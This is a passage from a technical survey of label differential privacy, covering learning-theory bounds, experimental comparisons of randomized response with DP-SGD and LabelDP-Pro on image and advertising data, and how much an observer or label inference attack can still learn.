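Only the corrections use up the privacy budget, and there can't be many of them. The error of the guesses can be measured by minus the logarithm of the probability that each guess gives to the true label, averaged over the examples. This average starts at $\ln K$ and can't fall below zero. Each correction lowers it by at least $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is a setting that determines the accuracy, so there are fewer than $\ln K/\eta^2$ corrections. At $\eta = 0.1$, that is at most 230 for ten labels and 460 for a hundred.

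Ghazi and colleagues prove that even with a curator, if $\delta$ is much smaller than $1/K$, the error on the training data must be at least of order $RL\sqrt{\ln K/(\varepsilon n)}$ on some problems. This bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as the ordinary error on new cases, so unlike in Zhao and colleagues' setting, the penalty doesn't fade relative to that error as $n$ grows. In the hard problems, each small group of examples has its own weights, which no other example affects, so the curator can't hide one person's label in an average over many people. The curator's error still grows more slowly than a local learner's as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the curator needs about ten times as much data as it would without privacy, while a local learner needs about a hundred times as much.

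The algorithm works only if $\delta$ is positive. Ghazi and colleagues left open whether a curator can achieve a similar bound with a pure guarantee ($\delta = 0$), or even an error that grows only as a power of $\ln K$.

### Central label DP compared with central full DP

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a curator gains at most a constant factor by protecting only the labels. Other theorems seem to contradict this, because they describe problems that a curator can solve easily under label DP but cannot solve under full DP. These theorems make no assumptions about how the features are distributed, and they measure the difficulty of a class of models in two ways.

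The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold models predict "ill" for everyone whose blood pressure is at or above some value. Thresholds can label any single reading either way, but none can label the lower of two readings "ill" and the higher one "healthy", so the VC dimension is 1. Without privacy, the number of examples a learner needs for a fixed accuracy and confidence is proportional to the VC dimension.

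The Littlestone dimension is defined by a game. In each round, an adversary names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the label. Some model in the class must agree with all the labels revealed so far. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner. For thresholds, the adversary can keep naming the middle of the range in which $t$ might still lie and revealing the opposite of each prediction. If there are 1,023 possible readings, this forces ten mistakes. If readings can be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes forever, so the dimension is infinite.

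Under full DP with an approximate guarantee, a curator can learn a class of yes/no models if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves the "only if" part, which means that a curator with this guarantee cannot learn thresholds over infinitely many values. Under label DP, Beimel and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension is enough, even with a pure guarantee. The table compares the two for thresholds, in orders of magnitude, at a fixed accuracy and $\varepsilon$.

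| Guarantee | Examples if there are $2^{32}$ possible values | Examples if there are infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Central label DP, pure | 1 | 1 |
| Local label DP, pure | 1 | 1 |
| Central full DP, approximate | At least 5 | Impossible |
| Central full DP, pure | At least 32 | Impossible |

The 32 is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values. The 5 is the iterated logarithm, written $\log^*$, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm to bring a number down to 1 or less.

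The row for local label DP follows from Esfandiari and colleagues' analysis of randomized response. For yes/no labels and a class of VC dimension $d$, they bound the excess risk by about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for randomized response and $\sqrt{d/(\varepsilon n)}$ for Beimel and colleagues' central method. For thresholds over any set of values, both bounds go to zero as $n$ grows. People can therefore learn some threshold classes without trusting anyone with their labels, even though a trusted curator cannot learn those classes under full DP.

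#### How public features help

Beimel and colleagues' learner shows where the difference comes from. For thresholds it might work like this:

1. The curator takes the blood pressure readings of 100 patients and ignores their diagnoses.
2. Thresholds can divide 100 readings in at most 101 ways. The curator picks one threshold for each.
3. It scores each of these candidates by how many diagnoses it predicts correctly among 1,000 other patients.
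4. It chooses one at random with the exponential mechanism, which favours high scores.

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the chosen threshold makes at most 15 more mistakes than the best candidate with 95% probability. Only the last two steps use the diagnoses. The first two use exact readings, which label DP allows because it treats them as public. Under full DP, the list of candidates could reveal a patient's reading.

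The proof guarantees much less than this example suggests. With its constants, guaranteeing at most 10% error when learning a threshold, at 95% confidence and $\varepsilon = 1$, takes about 1.3 million examples. We can use the theorem to compare how the requirement grows from one class to another, but not to decide how many patients a hospital should recruit.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that no part of the feature space is nearly empty and that risks change gradually. The first assumption lets a curator divide the space into cells before it looks at any data, and the second means that placing a boundary slightly wrong does little harm. Without these assumptions, every patient's reading, and the true threshold, might lie between 140.001 and 140.002. The curator would have to find that range before it could do anything useful, and full DP limits how much it can reveal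 about where the readings are.

A further result from Beimel and colleagues supports the explanation that full DP needs more examples because the curator doesn't know where the features lie. If the curator also has a public set of unlabelled examples from the same population, it can take its candidates from that set and protect both the features and the labels of its own patients. The number of examples it needs is then again proportional to the VC dimension.

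Convex optimization is a second case where label DP improves on full DP by more than a constant factor. Under full DP, the best possible excess risk grows with the number of weights in the model, but Ghazi and colleagues' bound for label DP doesn't depend on that number.

#### How large the gap is in practice

In practice, the set of values is finite, because a computer stores every reading with a limited number of digits. The iterated logarithm grows so slowly that it is at most 5 for any number of values up to $2^{65{,}536}$. For thresholds on a realistic grid, the proven amount of extra data needed for full DP with an approximate guarantee is therefore small.

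For richer classes, nobody knows exactly how many examples private learning needs. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) proves that on the order of $D \ln D$ examples are enough for any class of Littlestone dimension $D$. The first general upper bound, from 2020, was doubly exponential in $D$. The general lower bound is only of order $V + \log^* D$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, so a class with a small $V$ and a large $D$ might need few examples or many.

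The number of examples needed under full DP is still uncertain for halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) improves the best known bounds. With ten features and $2^{32}$ possible values for each, its method needs around 1,300 examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Any algorithm that satisfies full DP and outputs a halfspace, as this one does, needs at least about 50. Label DP needs about ten, the same order as learning without privacy. Karni and Tsfadia also note that no one has found a natural finite class with a gap as large as the general bounds would allow.

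### Enough data but too much computation

All of these results concern the number of examples needed, not computing time. Beimel and colleagues' learner scores every candidate, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Bassily and colleagues gave the first efficient general method for central label DP, which uses an ordinary learning algorithm as a building block. When some model in the class fits the labels exactly, the method needs about $\sqrt{V/\alpha}$ times as much data as learning without privacy, where $V$ is the VC dimension and $\alpha$ is the target error. With a VC dimension of 100 and a target error of 10%, the factor is about 32.

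In the local model, noisy labels can make an easy computation appear infeasible. The standard example is parity. Suppose each person has 100 yes/no attributes, and the label is 1 if the person has an odd number of the attributes in a hidden subset, and 0 otherwise.

With true labels, a computer can find the subset almost instantly from 125 examples. Each example gives one linear equation in 100 unknowns, in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. If the attributes are random, 125 such equations almost certainly have only one solution.

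Under randomized response at $\varepsilon = 1$, 26.9% of the equations are wrong, and the learner can't tell which. The chance that 100 equations are all correct is about 1 in 40 trillion. About 3,000 reports would still be enough to identify the true subset, because it would match about 73% of them and every other subset would match noticeably fewer. But testing every subset would mean checking $2^{100}$ of them.

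Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. Some methods are much faster than testing every subset, but cryptographers have generally assumed that none is efficient, and have designed encryption schemes around that assumption. If they are right, no efficient learner can find the subset from these reports. A different one-round randomizer would not help, because a phone can produce any pure $\varepsilon$-private message about a yes/no label by further randomizing a randomized response report.

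A curator can solve the same problem efficiently by dividing 10,000 people into 80 groups of 125 and solving each group's equations separately. Each group's solution counts as one vote, and all 80 votes will almost certainly be for the same subset. Changing one label affects only one group's vote, so the curator can add a little noise to the vote count and publish the winning subset if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a threshold of 25 votes is high enough, and 80 matching votes will pass it easily.

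This simple version relies on the features being random. Moran and Yan describe a more general approach that also protects the features. In a 2025 paper, Kaplan and coauthors gave efficient private algorithms for learning linear subspaces and showed how to use such algorithms to privately solve systems of linear equations, such as parity. The number of examples their algorithms need grows with the square of the number of unknowns. Moran and Yan reduce this to linear growth, but don't show that their method runs efficiently.

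## The cost in accuracy: what the experiments found

The theorems suggest that a curator helps most when $\varepsilon$ is small, but they leave out constants and mostly don't cover neural networks. Experiments on images with ten classes show the same pattern. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.5, a curator who adds noise to gradients usually does much better than a learner with randomized labels. Above about 2, the learner with randomized labels does better. Between those values, which one does better depends on the network and on how much the learner can learn from the images alone.

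### Randomized labels against noisy gradients

*LabelDP-Pro*, by Ghazi and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison. It tests six methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), all with ten classes. Four of the methods randomize labels, and label holders could run them themselves: plain randomized response, the same with a debiased loss, two-stage training, and ALIBI. In the other two, DP-SGD and LabelDP-Pro, a curator adds noise to gradients computed from the true labels.

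The networks were small. The one for CIFAR-10 had three convolutional layers and at most about 260,000 weights, while ResNet-18, a standard network for such images, has about 11 million. For each method, Ghazi and colleagues tried a grid of settings, averaged three runs of each, and reported the best average. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data | $\varepsilon$ | Best method with randomized labels | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro | Lead of LabelDP-Pro |
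|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 10.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 57.4 |
| | 0.2 | 10.9 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| | 0.5 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 11.6 |
| | 1 | 94.1 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| | 2 | 96.8 | 93.8 | 95.4 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 17.0 |
| | 0.2 | 17.9 | 29.8 | 30.8 | 12.9 |
| | 0.5 | 35.8 | 36.9 | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| | 1 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | −16.1 |
| | 2 | 77.6 | 51.4 | 52.0 | −25.6 |
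| | 10 | 83.5 | 63.6 | 63.7 | −19.8 |

The last column is recalculated from the accuracies, because the published differences leave out the best competitor in some rows. For MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$, the paper reports LabelDP-Pro's 11.0-point lead over two-stage training, although ALIBI came within 0.2 points of LabelDP-Pro.

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on MNIST, every method with randomized labels stayed close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. DP-SGD reached 87.9%, even though it protects the images as well as the labels. LabelDP-Pro's projection, which relies on public features, added another 5.0 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain therefore came from letting a curator use the true labels rather than from treating the features as public. This fits Zhao and colleagues' theorem that protecting only the labels gains a curator at most a constant factor.

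On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, the order reverses, with two-stage training reaching 60.9% accuracy and LabelDP-Pro 44.8%. One reason is that randomized labels become more accurate quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. With ten classes, 77% are wrong at $\varepsilon = 1$ but only 6% at $\varepsilon = 5$. The noise in gradients shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

The other reason is that randomizing a label uses the privacy budget only once, so the learner can then train a network of any size for any length of time. With noisy gradients, longer training needs more noise per step, and a larger network has more weights for the noise to affect.

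A curator can still match the local result by randomizing the labels itself.

### Where the order changes

Ghazi and colleagues also estimated the value of $\varepsilon$ above which plain randomized response becomes more accurate than LabelDP-Pro. This threshold rises with the number of classes and falls as $\delta$ gets smaller.

| Number of classes | Crossover | $\delta$ | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
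| 2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | $1/n$ | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 to 1.2 | $1/n^{1.1}$ | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 1.3 | $1/n^{1.2}$ | 1.0 to 1.1 |

Increasing the number of classes, $K$, makes randomized response less accurate because it leaves fewer labels unchanged, while the error bound for LabelDP-Pro grows only with a small power of $\ln K$. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the accuracy of LabelDP-Pro, which then needs more noise, but doesn't affect randomized response, which has a pure guarantee ($\delta = 0$).

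The crossover varies more when LabelDP-Pro is compared with the best method that uses randomized labels. It lies between $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ on CIFAR-10, and between $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$ on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. At $\varepsilon = 1$, LabelDP-Pro led by 5.2 points on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7 on KMNIST. At $\varepsilon = 2$, it trailed by 2.6 and 6.9 points, respectively.

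The choice of network can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, plain randomized response reached 17.0% in *LabelDP-Pro* and 60.0% in an earlier paper by Ghazi and colleagues, *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, which used ResNet-18 and mixup. At $\varepsilon = 2$, two-stage training scored 63.8% in *LabelDP-Pro* and 86.1% in the earlier paper.

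Better networks also improve accuracy when the curator adds the noise. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report 56.4% accuracy for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 43.5% for the small network. (Their own method protects the images and leaves the labels public.) Two-stage training with ResNet-18 reached 63.7%, so its lead over DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ shrinks from 17 points to 7 when both use stronger networks.

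Liu and Ding's 2026 experiments with BlockRR compared only methods that randomize labels, so they don't show where the crossover lies. The methods differed little in overall accuracy. On the first imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, at $\varepsilon = 1$, plain randomized response scored 53.7%, RRWithPrior 54.9% and BlockRR 55.1%, with reported variations of 2 to 4 points. When every class was weighted equally, plain randomized response did best, at 46.0%, against 43.3% for BlockRR and 38.4% for RRWithPrior.

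Tuning also gave BlockRR an advantage. On the second imbalanced version, its reported accuracy at each $\varepsilon$ up to 4 is the best result from trying seven values of one setting. At $\varepsilon = 1$, those results ranged from 55.6% to 58.3%, and the lowest came from the value that makes BlockRR identical to plain randomized response.

### Learning from the images first

Since label DP treats features as public, a network can be trained on the images before any labels are used. In a second experiment, Ghazi and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR, which teaches it to recognize altered copies of the same picture. They then used each private method to train a classifier on the features this network had learned.

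| $\varepsilon$ | Randomized response | RRWithPrior | PATE-FM | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 24.6 | – | 71.8 | 74.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 70.8 | – | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| 0.18 | 4.7 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| 0.29 | 5.1 | 76.8 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 78.1 | – | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| 1.6 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the learned features raised LabelDP-Pro's accuracy from 16.0% to 85.5%. RRWithPrior's prior came from a curator's counts of the true labels, so its column does not show a local method. SimCLR used the same images without noise, so DP-SGD does not provide full DP here. The PATE-FM figures come from Malek and colleagues, who learned from unlabelled images in a different way. Their method reached 95.5% without privacy, compared with 90.9% for the SimCLR classifier.

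Plain randomized response did worse than guessing at every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. Ghazi and colleagues attribute this to the strong noise, which left the classifier biased towards a few classes. But the noisy labels contained far more information than the classifier used. Suppose a learner sorts the 50,000 images into 100 clusters of 500, and 90% of the images in each cluster belong to one class. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, about 74 of the noisy labels in a cluster will be for that class, and about 47 will be for each of the others. The most common noisy label would match the cluster's main class in roughly 19 clusters out of 20, so giving that label to every image in the cluster would label about 85% of the images correctly.

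Research on mislabelled data shows that practical methods can do even better. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XMix*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing up to 98% of the labels at random. They were not testing a privacy mechanism, but their noise is essentially randomized response. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is redrawn uniformly from all $K$ classes, as their formula for the noise implies, the corresponding privacy parameter is

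$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(\frac{K}{\eta} - K + 1\right).$$

XMix selects images whose neighbours in a feature space have the same label. It keeps those labels and treats the other images as unlabelled. The table compares it with two earlier methods, UNICON and ProMix, which learn from the CIFAR-10 images alone.

| Labels redrawn | Equivalent $\varepsilon$ | ProMix | UNICON | XMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
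| 80% | 1.25 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| 92% | 0.63 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 93.9 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 55.1 | 80.8 | 92.7 |
| 98% | 0.19 | 42.0 | 50.6 | 56.5 |

LabelDP-Pro with SimCLR features had an accuracy between 86.6% and 87.7% over a similar range of $\varepsilon$. These figures suggest that a local learner could become more accurate than LabelDP-Pro at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.6 with UNICON and between 0.19 and 0.42 with XMix, both well below the earlier estimate of 1.2 to 1.3. When $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.2, learning with a curator is still about 30 points more accurate.

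However, XMix has an advantage over LabelDP-Pro because its features come from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of other images. When Li and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with SimCLR in a weaker version of XMix, accuracy at the equivalent of $\varepsilon = 0.75$ fell from 91.2% to 87.2%, about the same as LabelDP-Pro. A curator could also use DINOv2 and would probably be more accurate with it. The experiments therefore show that local methods can work at a much smaller $\varepsilon$ than earlier results suggested, but they do not show where the crossover would lie if central and local methods used the same features.

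Esfandiari and colleagues found in 2021 that grouping similar images improves accuracy. They sorted the images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters per dataset and trained logistic regression models on the noisy labels. Their clustering mechanism did better than randomized response and DP-SGD over a wide range of $\varepsilon$ on all three datasets. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its accuracy fell sharply when they used very few clusters, because each cluster then mixed too many different images.

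Their comparison probably makes the clustering mechanism look better than it is. They used the recommended settings, which give a guarantee of $3\varepsilon$ once the error in the privacy theorem is corrected. If their graphs show the nominal $\varepsilon$, a point plotted at 0.5 has a guarantee of 1.5 for the clustering mechanism but 0.5 for plain randomized response. They also divide each accuracy by that of a model trained without privacy, which hides how poorly logistic regression does on CIFAR-10 even without privacy.

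### A hundred classes

Malek and colleagues compared the $\varepsilon$ that PATE-FM, which needs a curator, and ALIBI, which doesn't, required for similar accuracy.

| Data | Approximate accuracy | $\varepsilon$ for PATE-FM | $\varepsilon$ for ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| | 85% | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| | 72% | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 715 | 6.3 |
| | 51% | 16 | 3.0 |
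| | 31% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

PATE-FM's $\varepsilon$ was five to seven times smaller with ten classes, but at least four times larger with a hundred. In the hundred-class experiment, each of the 100 teachers had only about five labels per class to learn from, so the result does not necessarily contradict the theorems, in which more classes favour the curator.

PATE-FM's lead over ALIBI on CIFAR-10 may also be due less to the curator than it appears, because PATE-FM learns from unlabelled images and ALIBI does not. UNICON also learns from unlabelled images, and it reached 93.9% accuracy at the equivalent of $\varepsilon = 1.25$, slightly better than PATE-FM's 93.7% at $\varepsilon = 1.6$.

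Methods that randomize the labels have become much more accurate on CIFAR-100. At $\varepsilon = 3$ with ResNet-18, two-stage training reached 28.7% accuracy and ALIBI reached 55.0%. XMix, which uses pretrained features, reached 68.0% at the equivalent of $\varepsilon = 2.5$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, ALIBI and two-stage training were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 74.1%.

### Advertising data and user-level privacy

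Photographs suit these methods unusually well. Two pictures that look alike usually show the same kind of object, so a label that differs from those of similar pictures is probably wrong. In advertising, two very similar people may correctly have different labels, because one buys and the other doesn't.

Ghazi and colleagues tested user-level privacy on a month of traffic from Criteo, an online advertising company, training on 200,000 users and evaluating on another 50,000. The model predicted whether a person's final click on an advertisement would lead to a purchase. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and training without privacy gave about 0.82.

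| $\varepsilon$ per user | Examples per user | Randomized response | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.537 | 0.668 | 0.768 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.789 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.605 | 0.712 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.804 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.773 |

Under randomized response, a user's privacy budget is divided among their labels. With five examples at $\varepsilon = 1$, each label gets only 0.2, so 55% of the reports are true, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. The curator instead adds up each user's gradients and clips the total, so it doesn't have to divide $\varepsilon$ by the number of examples. Going from two examples per user to ten at $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered AUC by 0.105 under randomized response and by only 0.021 under LabelDP-Pro.

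Randomized response did better than LabelDP-Pro only with two examples per user at $\varepsilon = 5$, where each label gets $\varepsilon = 2.5$. Public features also helped more here than on images. At $\varepsilon = 1$ with five examples per user, LabelDP-Pro beat DP-SGD by 0.055, more than half of the gap between DP-SGD and training without privacy. LabelDP-Pro took more computing time, at 316 seconds per epoch with five examples per user, compared with 206 for DP-SGD and 18 for randomized response.

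The experiment may understate how accurate a local method can be. When a user had fewer examples than the limit, Ghazi and colleagues repeated some of that user's examples to reach it. Since the number of advertisements a person saw is a public feature, an advertiser with a single label for that person could instead use the whole $\varepsilon$ on that label. They also didn't test ALIBI or two-stage training on these data.

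Other experiments protect only one label at a time, even when each person contributes many. In a 2021 paper, Ghazi and colleagues used a million film ratings by 6,040 people. At $\varepsilon = 3$, two-stage training predicted ratings with a typical error of 0.891 stars, compared with 0.868 without privacy. But people gave about 166 ratings on average, so the guarantee for an average person's full set of ratings is much weaker, at about $\varepsilon = 500$.

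### Why the same epsilon can mean different things

Methods that randomize labels define $\varepsilon$ by replacement, but Rao and colleagues define it by adding or removing a record. Their method's 56.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ could therefore come with a guarantee as weak as $\varepsilon = 2$ under replacement. Two-stage training with ResNet-18 reaches 86.1% at $\varepsilon = 2$, so its lead might be 30 points instead of 7 if both methods used the replacement definition.

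A similar doubt applies to LabelDP-Pro, because Ghazi and colleagues define label DP by replacement but do not say which definition their software used to calculate $\varepsilon$. Replacing a label swaps one clipped gradient for another, which can change the sum by twice as much as adding or removing one. If the software assumed add-or-remove, the true $\varepsilon$ could be up to twice the stated one. LabelDP-Pro would still be far ahead on MNIST, where its 92.9% at a stated 0.2 beats ALIBI's 82.5% at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, however, the true $\varepsilon$ for its 40.2% at a stated 0.5 could be as high as 1, where two-stage training reached 60.9%.

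The stated $\varepsilon$ values also leave out the privacy loss from tuning. For LabelDP-Pro on MNIST, trying all 36 combinations of training settings at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ each would give a total of 7.2 under simple composition, although better accounting would give a lower total. Methods that randomize the labels avoid this extra loss only if the learner tunes on noisy labels. Their published accuracies come from test sets with true labels, and a learner who has only noisy labels might choose worse settings.

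A provable $\varepsilon$ is only an upper limit on what an algorithm reveals, and some limits are much looser than others. For plain randomized response, the limit is exact for each report. PATE-FM's $\varepsilon$ of 715 may reflect the difficulty of analysing its votes more than how much they reveal. Malek and colleagues warn that ranking algorithms by provable $\varepsilon$ alone can favour a less private algorithm whose analysis is tighter.

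## What an observer can still infer about a label

Label DP limits how far a report can move an observer's estimate of a label, but not how much the observer already knew. Suppose a patient's age and symptoms make flu 90% likely, and the patient runs randomized response on the diagnosis at $\varepsilon = 1$. An observer who sees the report "flu" can raise the estimate to about 96%. The report "not flu" lowers it to about 77%, so flu is still the better guess.

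### How much the odds can change

Let $o$ be the output that the observer sees, and let $a$ and $b$ be two possible labels for one person. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr[y = a \mid o]}{\Pr[y = b \mid o]} = \frac{\Pr[o \mid y = a]}{\Pr[o \mid y = b]} \cdot \frac{\Pr[y = a]}{\Pr[y = b]}.$$

The last fraction is the observer's odds before seeing the output, based on the features and anything else the observer knows. The fraction before it compares the chance of the same output under two labels for the same person. If everything else in the dataset stays fixed, pure label DP keeps this fraction between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. In the flu example, odds of 9 to 1 become either 24.5 to 1 or 3.3 to 1.

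For a yes/no label, an observer who starts with an estimate of $p$ therefore ends between

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{\varepsilon}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) derives this range for an observer who wants to know whether someone is in a dataset, and the algebra is the same for a yes/no label. It also shows that the starting estimate that can rise the most is $1/(1 + e^{\varepsilon/2})$.

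| $\varepsilon$ | Starting estimate that can rise most | Highest final estimate | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 84.8 |

Under an approximate guarantee, the estimate can fall outside the range, and the chance of this can be larger than $\delta$. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee criticized them in a survey. If the published totals satisfy differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the manager's estimate stays between about 48% and 52% with at least 99% probability.

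### When one person's label depends on another's

The limit of $e^{\varepsilon}$ is defined for datasets that differ in one label. It applies directly to an observer who already knows all the other labels, and also when the labels are independent given the features and whatever else the observer knows. Kazan and colleagues point out that assuming independence may be unreasonable for a contagious disease.

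*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) gives the example of identical twins whose data always match. To learn whether one twin is ill, an observer has to compare "both ill" with "both healthy". These datasets differ in two labels, so by group privacy the odds can change by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, or $e^{n\varepsilon}$ for $n$ people whose data always match.

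Suppose four people share a home, and either all of them catch an infection or none do. The observer starts with a 10% estimate that they are infected, and all four report "ill" at $\varepsilon = 1$. One report would raise the estimate to 23%, but the four together raise it to 86%. The central model has the same weakness, because a curator's noisy total can also change the odds by a factor of $e^{4}$.

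An observer can infer less when the dependence between people's data is weaker. Ghosh and Kleinberg measure how strongly each person's data influence the odds for each other person. If the total influence on any one person is at most $s$, where $s$ is below 1, the observer's odds can change by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon/(1-s)}$. At $s = 0.5$, this is $e^{4\varepsilon}$. Once the total influence exceeds 1, no multiple of $\varepsilon$ bounds the change in every case.

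*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) interprets the guarantee without any assumption about dependence, by comparing an observer's conclusions with those the same observer would have reached without one person's data. In the shared home, the other three reports alone would have raised the estimate for the fourth person from 10% to 69%. That person's own report accounts only for the rise from 69% to 86%.

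### The un-noising objection

A 2021 workshop paper, *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, argues that label DP protects people much less than it appears to, because an adversary can use the features to "un-noise" the labels. Suppose 10,000 patients have the same features, and everyone with those features has flu. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each patient's report is true only 52.5% of the time. But most of the 10,000 reports will almost certainly be "flu", so an observer who knows that patients with these features all have the same diagnosis can infer that each of them has flu.

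The paper relates the privacy loss to Jeffreys' divergence, a measure of how much the features of people with one label differ from those of people with the other. A short calculation shows where the connection comes from. If an observer learns a person's features $x$ and noisy label $\tilde{y}$ at the same time, the logarithm of the odds changes by

$$\ln \frac{\Pr[x \mid y = 1]}{\Pr[x \mid y = 0]} + \ln \frac{\Pr[\tilde{y} \mid y = 1]}{\Pr[\tilde{y} \mid y = 0]}.$$

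Label DP limits the second term to $\varepsilon$ but does not limit the first. If 10% of all patients have flu but one patient's features raise that patient's chance to 90%, the first term is $\ln 81$, or about 4.4. A report of flu at $\varepsilon = 1$ adds 1, for a total of about 5.4. The average of the first term over people with label 1, minus its average over people with label 0, is Jeffreys' divergence.

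*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* concludes that the privacy guarantee is strong exactly when no good classifier exists. For example, suppose half of all patients are ill, and a blood test gives normally distributed results with the same spread for ill and healthy patients. If the two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart, Jeffreys' divergence between the two groups' results is 0.25, and the best classifier is right 60% of the time. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the divergence is 4, and the best classifier is right 84% of the time.

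In *Label differential privacy and private training data release*, Busa-Fekete, Munoz Medina and colleagues (2023) develop the objection further by proving that adding noise to the labels alone can give an arbitrarily weak guarantee when the features are drawn from a distribution that depends on the private label. Their alternative, which replaces some of the training examples with synthetic ones, offers a much better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy if the synthetic examples are realistic.

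### Measuring the attacker's advantage

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* that observers can often predict the labels, but that this alone is not a failure of privacy. They test the simplest attack, which runs the trained model on the public features of its own training examples and uses the predictions as guesses of the labels. The table gives some of their results in percent.

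| Data and method | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on new examples | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PATE-FM | 1 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, RRWithPrior with a prior from other data | 0.1 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10, RRWithPrior without such a prior | 0.1 | 15.5 | 15.8 |

The attack is about as accurate on the training examples as the model is on new ones, so the model shows no sign of having memorized particular labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the accuracy came from the prior rather than the private labels.

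Wu and colleagues also prove that no values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero can guarantee that an attack's accuracy stays below 100%. If the features fully determine the label, an attacker who knows the rule can infer every label without seeing any output. Even a model with $\varepsilon = 0$, which reveals nothing about its training labels, can predict them well. For example, a hospital could publish a rule from a medical textbook without looking at its patients' diagnoses, and the rule would still predict most of them correctly.

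They therefore compare the attack with the Bayes classifier, which knows the exact probability of each label given the features and always picks the likeliest one. No method can do better without information from the training labels. The attacker's advantage is the attack's expected accuracy minus that of the Bayes classifier. If each label is independent of the other examples, Wu and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most

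$$1 - \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace one patient's diagnosis with a fixed label before training. The output now contains no information about the true diagnosis, so the attacker can't do better than the Bayes classifier for this patient.
2. Put the true diagnosis back. Label DP ensures that this changes the probability of a correct guess by at most the amount in the formula.
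3. Average over all patients.

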